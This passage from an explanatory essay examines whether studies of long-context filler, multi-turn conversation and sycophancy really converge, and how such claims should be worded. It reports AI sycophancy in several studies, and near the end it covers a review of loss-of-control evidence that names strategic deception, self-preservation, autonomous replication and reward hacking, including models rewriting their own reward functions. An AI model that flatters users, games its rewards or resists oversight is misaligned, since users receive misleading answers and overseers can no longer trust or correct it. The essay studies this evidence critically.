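These inputs ranged only from 512 to 2,048 tokens, which limited how much effect length could have. Two models tested between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens showed a similar contrast, about 32% against 2% to 3%, but that range also spans only a factor of four. Among inputs without contradictions, attention mass explained 2% to 10% of the variation, so it mostly tracks the harm contradictions do. Liu also didn't change the attention directly to see whether accuracy would change, so attention mass may predict the failures without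 causing them.

### Why masking does more than add length

Masking filler text does more than add length, although it seems to be the purest way to add it because the model can't read the masked text. If the evidence ends at position 50 and the question starts at position 30,051, with masked filler between them, the model sees a short text with a gap of 30,000 positions in the middle, as if someone had cut most of the pages out of a book without renumbering the rest.

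The gap matters because many models use rotary position encoding, which rotates parts of each token's representation by an angle that depends on its position. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (2026) describes how this makes the attention score between two tokens depend on the distance between them. Distance alone can't explain Liu's result, because the evidence was just as far from the question when the neutral text was visible. Liu attributes the result to long empty gaps that never occur in training. This is plausible, but the effect varies by model, and masking did much less harm to Qwen2.5-0.5B.

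Du and colleagues' own results also suggest that masking does extra harm. On GSM8K, Llama lost 19.6 points with masked text and 12.3 with visible essays. If masking only removed the distraction of reading the essays, the loss with masked text should have been no larger.

Liu repeated the masking experiment on 1,000 MMLU questions with Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B. With 30,000 masked tokens, both models lost 11 to 18 points of accuracy, so the original finding holds in other models. But Liu disputes the conclusion that length caused the loss.

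An empty gap can't explain everything, though. When Du and colleagues put the whitespace before the evidence, the evidence and the question were next to each other, and Llama still lost 19.4 points on MMLU. But whitespace may not be neutral either. Liu compared several fillers on MMLU with Qwen2.5-1.5B at 4,096 tokens:

| Filler | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 59.1% |
| Neutral text | 57.5% |
| Masked text | 53.9% |
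| Whitespace | 36.0% |

These inputs were the same length, but performance varied widely with the filler, so at most one of the fillers can show the effect of length alone. Whitespace lowered performance by far the most, perhaps because models rarely see thousands of blank tokens in a row.

The result with the essays is harder to explain. They are ordinary visible prose, mostly unrelated to the exam questions, and adding 7,500 tokens of them lowered Llama's MMLU score by 21.4 points. The essays might compete for attention in a way that random words and repeated sentences don't, but neither study measured this. Liu didn't test visible filler on MMLU beyond 4,096 tokens.

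### Visible filler in other studies

Liu's retrieval results come from one artificial task and models with at most 3 billion parameters. Other studies address some of these limits and suggest that the effect of neutral text depends on the model and the task.

Gao and colleagues surrounded a relevant passage with a repeated filler sentence and increased the input from 4,000 to 128,000 tokens. On four sets of factual questions, the larger model, Qwen3-Next-80B, was at most 1.5 points less accurate at 128,000 tokens than at 4,000. Llama-3.1-8B lost 1 to 4 points on three of the sets but 16.5 on HotpotQA, which requires combining facts. A long input might therefore impair reasoning without impairing recall of a single code.

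Models differed in a similar way on mathematics problems. Zhang and colleagues found that when the input included 64,000 tokens of neutral prose, Qwen2.5-7B solved 90% of the problems at the end but only 58% of those in the middle. For three of the other four models compared, the two scores were within 2 points of each other. The prose contained no rival problems, so competition of the kind Liu studied probably doesn't explain Qwen's lower score in the middle. Length alone doesn't explain it either, because the input was just as long when the problems were at the end.

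Competition and length can also both matter. In *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026) gave the small model Phi-2 short excerpts from 20 passages, one of which contained the answer. When the other 19 excerpts closely matched the question, the model gave the exact answer to 24.5% of the questions. Replacing 15 of them with less relevant excerpts of similar length raised this to 30.5%. With only the excerpt containing the answer, the score was 52.5%. The replacement recovered 6 of the 28 points lost. The remaining loss could come from length, from the four close matches that stayed, or from weaker competition from the replacements.

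Gao and colleagues found that length could matter even when distractors were present. They started with inputs of about 131,000 tokens and removed either passages on the same topic as the question or random passages. Both methods improved accuracy by nearly the same amount until about 47,000 tokens remained. If only same-topic passages did harm, removing them should have helped more. But random passages can also distract the model a little, so this isn't a pure test of length.

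Newer commercial models seem to handle irrelevant text well, at least on simpler tasks. In *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 answered every question correctly with about 20,000 tokens of unrelated filler, but their accuracy fell when the filler consisted of records in the same format as the evidence. *MUDDLE* (2026) reports that random documents barely affected GPT-5-mini and that documents on the same topic did slightly more harm.

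*Distractor-Aware Truncation* (2026) tested the reverse change by removing irrelevant text while keeping the evidence. Cutting inputs to a quarter of their length this way significantly improved the smaller Claude models' scores on one benchmark. The removed text had therefore done some harm, but the result doesn't show whether its content or its length was responsible.

### Which claims conflict?

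Much of the apparent contradiction arises because the studies measured different outcomes. Liu measured whether a model can recall a stated fact, while Du and colleagues mainly measured whether it can solve a problem. Where both studied something like recall, they broadly agree. Llama could still recite nearly all the MMLU problems after 30,000 tokens of essays, and Qwen2.5-1.5B could still recall a code after 32,000 tokens of neutral text. Liu also accepts that length may harm reasoning.

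The real disagreement is over what the masking experiment means. Du and colleagues attribute the drop in performance to length itself. Liu shows that in a retrieval task, masked text does serious harm, while the same text does almost none when visible. This is strong evidence that masking isn't a neutral way to add length, but it doesn't show that length was harmless on MMLU.

Researchers could test this most directly by adding one condition to Liu's MMLU replication, with 30,000 tokens of visible neutral text between each question and its answer options. They could use the same models and questions, and measure attention on the evidence as well as accuracy. They would also need a condition without filler.

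| Result with visible neutral text | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy barely falls | The empty gap, not the length, caused most of the loss with masked text |
| Accuracy falls, but attention on the evidence stays high | Length harms problem solving in some way other than by drawing attention from the evidence |
| Accuracy and attention on the evidence both fall | The filler drew attention away, through its content or the sheer number of tokens |

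In the third case, the team could repeat the test with equal lengths of random words, a repeated sentence and the original essays. If all three harmed performance about equally, the number of tokens would be the more likely cause, but the essays' content would be more likely if they did much more harm than the other two.

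## How should a claim of convergence be tested and worded?

Most of the apparent conflict between the two filler studies disappeared when their tasks and outcomes were side by side. The same comparison can break up an apparent agreement. A writer who wants to say that studies converge can check the claim in five steps:

1. State which kind of agreement the claim is about: existence, size, order or cause.
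2. Write out each study's construct, task, metric, baseline and models.
3. Look for sources of error that the studies share, such as a judge, a dataset or a family of models.
4. Ask what result would have counted as disagreement, and whether the studies could have produced it.
5. Word the claim no more strongly than the evidence allows.

The wording comes last because anyone who already knows the results can write a sentence broad enough to cover them all. The second step, comparing the tests, usually falls to the person making the claim, since most of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed did not compare their benchmarks with similar tests.

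### Do assistants get worse as conversations grow longer?

Suppose a survey article states that "studies converge that AI assistants get worse as conversations grow longer". Parts of this claim already appear in the literature. For example, Ye and colleagues suggest that sycophancy can intensify over repeated interactions, and cite two of the three sources below together.

The third source is the best-known study of multi-turn conversation, *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025). Laban, Hayashi and colleagues split 600 complete instructions into pieces. In one example, the user first asks how long it will take Jay to get ready for a snowball fight, and only later mentions that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that some of them melt. GPT-4o-mini played the user and revealed at most one piece per message. On average, 15 models scored 39% lower than when they got the whole instruction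 in one message. When they got all the pieces as a list in one message, they kept about 95% of their whole-instruction score, so the rewording needed to split the instructions explains little of the loss.

Jain, Park and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, collected two weeks of real chatbot use from 38 students, averaging about 34,000 tokens per student. They then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts, with and without this history. They took the conflicts from forum posts where the forum had blamed the poster, and counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't hint that the user had done anything wrong.

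Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analysed about 38,000 real conversations. An automated grader found sycophancy in 18% of the conversations where users pushed back and 9% of those where they didn't.

| | Laban and colleagues | Jain and colleagues | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construct | Completing a task whose details arrive gradually | Excessive approval of the user | Excessive agreement or praise |
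| Task | Code, database queries, maths and three others | Advice on ten conflicts | Whatever guidance users asked for |
| Metric | Mostly automatic checks of the answer | GPT-4o as judge | Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge |
| Baseline | The same instruction in one message | The same question without a history | Other conversations, without pushback |
| Models | 15, from eight families | Five | Claude only |

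None of the three headline comparisons is between shorter and longer conversations. Laban and colleagues did vary the number of pieces in a smaller experiment, with 31 instructions and two models. Both models already did much worse with two pieces, and splitting the instruction into as many as eight made little further difference, so performance dropped at the second message rather than declining steadily. In another experiment, they added a final message that repeated all the pieces, and GPT-4o's score rose from 59.1% to 76.6% even though the conversation was longer.

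Length is also a poor explanation for much of what Jain and colleagues found. In Claude Sonnet 4, GPT 4.1 Mini and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the full history raised sycophancy by 2, 4 and 12 percentage points. A memory profile, which condenses the history into facts about the user, raised it by 33, 16 and 45 points. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, which may account for some of the difference.

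Their closest test of length used unrelated conversations as long as each user's history. These raised sycophancy by 5 points in GPT 4.1 Mini, 9 in Gemini and 15 in Llama 4 Scout. The Llama result is the least reliable, because the researchers had to exclude 55% of the unrelated conversations after the model responded with gibberish.

Conversations with pushback are probably longer on average, but Anthropic doesn't report their length. The gap may also be partly built into the metric, because the grader considered, among other things, whether Claude maintained its position when challenged, and Claude can fail that test only if someone challenges it. The mix of topics matters less. Users push back more often in conversations about relationships, where sycophancy is also more common, but given the published rates, this overlap would produce a gap of only about one point.

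### Shared errors and possible disagreement

The three studies share few obvious errors. They used different judges, and Laban and colleagues could check most answers without a judge. This makes it unlikely that a single faulty instrument produced all three results, but it doesn't make failed database queries and undeserved approval the same failure.

A study would count against existence agreement if models did equally well or better in the supposedly harder condition. All three designs allowed for that result, and some models did not get clearly worse. GPT 5.1 showed no significant change with either the history or the memory profile. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests how models use evidence from earlier interactions, GPT-5's performance stayed nearly stable as the conversation state changed, while smaller models got worse.

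In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), a benchmark built from real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on later ones, and every other model tested also got worse. But patients' follow-up questions differ from their first and may be harder to answer.

There is almost no evidence about whether the two multi-model studies rank models in the same order, because only Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Scout appear in both, and two models are too few to establish an order. Their losses in split conversations were almost the same, at 35.5% for Gemini and 33.9% for Llama. Llama became more sycophantic than Gemini with the full history, but Gemini became far more sycophantic with the memory profile.

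Researchers also disagree about the cause. Laban and colleagues attribute the problem to models answering too early and then relying on their own mistakes. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) attributes it to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean. Anthropic suggests that training for empathy, combined with hearing only one side of a story, makes it harder for Claude to stay neutral under pressure.

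The only remaining agreement is that a failure exists, and even that is limited. Both sycophancy studies found more sycophancy under certain conditions, but the third study found a different failure.

| Version | Wording |
|---|---|
| Weak | Some AI models have done worse in some conversations. |
| Fair | Models completed fewer tasks correctly when simulated users spread an instruction over several messages. Other studies found more sycophancy in several models that had a record of the user's earlier chats, and in Claude conversations with pushback. These results don't establish a steady decline with length or a common cause. |
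| Overstated | Independent studies converge on the finding that AI assistants deteriorate as conversations grow longer. |

The weak version of the claim is true but almost uninformative. The fair version is three sentences long because the studies have so little in common.

### A study to connect them

A bridging study would run both kinds of test on the same models and change one element at a time. Li, Li and colleagues (2026) give a good example of such a change in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*. They replayed conversations in which users had revealed an instruction piece by piece, keeping the users' messages but replacing the model's earlier replies with "Acknowledged." The average score rose from 0.550 to 0.577 on a scale from 0 to 1.

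The shorter history could have caused the improvement, so the researchers retested 264 of the conversations, repeating the word that replaced each reply until it matched the original reply's length. The gain was 0.068, compared with 0.069 for the short version, which shows that the improvement came from removing the content of the replies rather than from shortening the conversation.

A bridging study for the claim about long conversations could take four steps:

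| Run | Task | Metric | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Maths problem, revealed in pieces | Any wrong answer | The same problem in one message |
| 2 | Request for advice, revealed in pieces | Any wrong verdict | The same request in one message |
| 3 | As in run 2 | Only wrong verdicts that favour the user | As in run 2 |
| 4 | As in run 2 | As in run 3 | The same request in one message, after an equally long unrelated conversation |

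Run 2 changes only the task, run 3 only the metric and run 4 only the baseline. If the failure is common in run 3 but disappears in run 4, conversation length explains it better than splitting the request does. A further run could replace the pieces of the request with a real user's history.

The advice requests would have to include some from users who had done nothing wrong. Jain and colleagues included only users whom the forum had blamed, so every wrong verdict on their ten conflicts favours the user and the two metrics can't be told apart. The team would also need to test many models in order to compare rankings.

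Splitting requests that require a search creates another difference. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) reports that turning a full question into conversational pieces changes what a search system finds, even when the meaning stays the same. Performance could then drop because the search found worse documents, rather than because of how the model handled the conversation.

### Separating the task from the metric

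Changing one element at a time can miss cases in which the effect of the task depends on the metric. A two-by-two design can reveal these cases by scoring each of two tasks with both metrics. Campbell and Fiske's matrix crosses traits with methods in much the same way.

In an invented example, users state a mistaken view in every conversation. One team gives models maths problems and counts all wrong answers. Another asks for advice and counts only wrong verdicts that favour the user. Both find that failures rise by 12 percentage points in long conversations, and a survey article reports that the studies converge on 12 points. A bridging study then fills in the two missing combinations:

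| Increase in failures, in points | Any wrong answer | Only wrong answers that favour the user |
|---|---|---|
| Maths | 12 | 4 |
| Advice | 20 | 12 |

Switching from maths to advice adds 8 points with either metric, and switching to the narrower metric removes 8 points with either task. The two published results match only because the second team changed both the task and the metric, and the effects cancelled out.

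If the two new results had both been 4, the task's effect would have depended on the metric. Switching to advice would have lowered the increase by 8 points with the broad metric and raised it by 8 with the narrow one, so the team would have had to report all four results separately.

Such comparisons need large samples. With 500 short and 500 long conversations in each cell, and failure rates near 30%, the margin of error on each increase would be about 6 points. The difference between two cells' increases would have a margin of about 8 points, which is as large as the effects in the example.

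### When can a meta-analysis pool different measures?

A meta-analysis averages the results of several studies. It can include different measures if there is evidence that they measure the same construct, if their results can be put on a common scale, and if the average answers a question someone has. Researchers often create the common scale by dividing each effect by its standard deviation. This removes the units, but it would work just as well for temperature and humidity, so it isn't evidence that the measures belong together.

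Averages can also hide effects in opposite directions. In the replay experiment by Li and colleagues, the average gain of 0.027 combined a loss of 0.149 for DeepSeek V3.2 with an average gain of about 0.07 for the other four models. Results by task ranged from a gain of 0.223 for calling software functions to a loss of 0.133 for writing code. A developer who read only the average might delete old replies from every conversation and make a coding assistant worse.

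A prediction interval gives the range in which the true effect in a new, similar study would probably fall. Its approximate 95% limits are:

average ± 1.96 × √(spread² + standard error²)

The spread describes how much the true effects vary between studies, and the standard error describes how uncertain the average is. In Landy and colleagues' project, the average effect of extreme first offers was 1.04, with a spread of 0.78 across about 13 designs, which makes the standard error at least 0.22. The confidence interval for the average runs from about 0.6 to 1.5, so the average effect is clearly positive. The prediction interval runs from about −0.5 to 2.6, so a team with a new design could still find no effect or an effect in the opposite direction. Allowing for the small number of designs would widen the prediction interval further.

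When the prediction interval is this wide, the average describes the studies as a group better than it predicts any one of them. It is then useful to learn which differences in design produce the spread, and a bridging study is the most direct way to find out.

### Grading evidence that nobody can pool

When studies vary too much for an average to mean anything, reviewers can still grade each one. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) did this in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*. Loss of control is the possibility that developers can no longer reliably predict or steer an AI system. They assessed 19 studies of eight properties that could contribute to it, making 25 assessments in all because some studies covered several properties.

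Three of the researchers independently scored each assessment for construct validity, content validity and external validity (whether the result would hold outside the experiment). They scored each type of validity as "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient", and the majority score counted. One "insufficient" among the three resulting scores made the evidence "speculative". Otherwise, at least two scores of "reasonable" made the property "highly plausible", or "highly implausible" if the study had found evidence against it. Fewer than two made it "weakly" plausible or implausible. The researchers then combined the verdicts for each property and checked how these would change with stricter or more generous scoring.

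| Property | Assessments | Verdict | Stricter scoring | More generous scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |
| Agency (acting and planning independently) | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Persuasion, reward hacking and self-preservation | 2 each | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
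| Goal misgeneralization (pursuing a wrong goal that worked in training) | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Autonomous replication | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Situational awareness (a model's knowledge of itself and its circumstances) | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |

No assessment received a verdict of "reasonable" for external validity. The verdicts describe the strength of the evidence, not the probability of the danger. They cover systems available up to mid-2025, so they may have little bearing on current ones. Uuk and colleagues also chose studies partly for their influence, which probably favoured striking positive results.

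The scores are uncertain. All three raters agreed on 60% of them, and a multi-rater kappa was only 0.24. Kappa is low partly because almost 79% of the ratings were "proceed with caution", and an agreement coefficient less sensitive to this imbalance was 0.67. The raters also had access to AI-generated critiques of the studies, so their judgments may not have been fully independent.

The rubric covers whether each study's results agree with other measures of the same construct, but its rule for combining studies leaves this out and uses only their verdicts. Uuk and colleagues cite the "convergence" of two independent studies of reward hacking, which means exploiting flaws in how success is rewarded. They also write that the two "operationalize related but distinct phenomena". In one, reasoning models gamed the specification of a task. In the other, models trained in a series of environments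 that were easy to game went on to rewrite their own reward functions, in fewer than 1% of cases. Both studies show that models can exploit a flawed measure of success, but not that the two behaviours are equally common or have the same cause.

### Would these demands stall practical work?

A developer could object that nobody can run a bridging study every time a problem appears. Loose terms help people notice problems before anyone can define them, and a team that had waited for an agreed definition of sycophancy might have missed the problem. Ye and colleagues criticise the term as vague but accept that a broad construct isn't a problem in itself.

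The objection is right when the goal is to find problems. Anthropic used a broad definition of sycophancy and found it in 25% of conversations about relationships, compared with 9% overall. It then wrote training scenarios based on the ways users push back. In a later test on relationship guidance, Claude Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6. Anthropic can't say how much of the improvement came from the new training, but the broad definition let it see where to look. Uuk and colleagues similarly argue that when loss of control could cause irreversible harm, weak evidence is a reason to look for better evidence rather than dismiss the risk.

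It is a weaker argument against the procedure, most of which takes little work. Writing out the five elements of three studies takes a few hours. Even large experiments can be affordable. Laban and colleagues estimate that their more than 200,000 simulated conversations cost about $5,000.

The objection fails when a decision depends on one score. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, it reported changes designed to reduce sycophancy, but Ye and colleagues note that the model remained substantially sycophantic on ELEPHANT's requests for advice. A company that approved a release because its model no longer abandoned correct answers would have no evidence about how the model responds to someone describing a quarrel with a friend.

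Legislation makes claims of convergence more consequential. California's SB 1119, a bill on children's use of companion chatbots, would require operators to prevent "excessively sycophantic" replies. According to the analysis by the state's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 1119* (2026), the June 2026 version of the bill defines these as replies likely to substantially impair the user's autonomy or decisions. It also provides for yearly independent audits and penalties of up to $15,000 per child for each intentional violation.

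An auditor's choice of test could decide the outcome. A chatbot that keeps its correct answers but praises every essay would pass the reversal test and fail the praise test. Neither test measures impaired autonomy, so the auditor would also need evidence that the score predicts it.

The same version of the bill would by default limit a child to one hour per conversation. Lecher (2026) reported in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media* that in September 2026 the state's governor signed a set of child-safety bills that included limits on chatbot sessions. Such limits may be justified for other reasons, such as preventing overuse. But a legislator who relied on the overstated claim about long conversations would expect them to keep a chatbot's answers reliable, and in the experiments by Laban and colleagues the models were already doing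 much worse by the second message.
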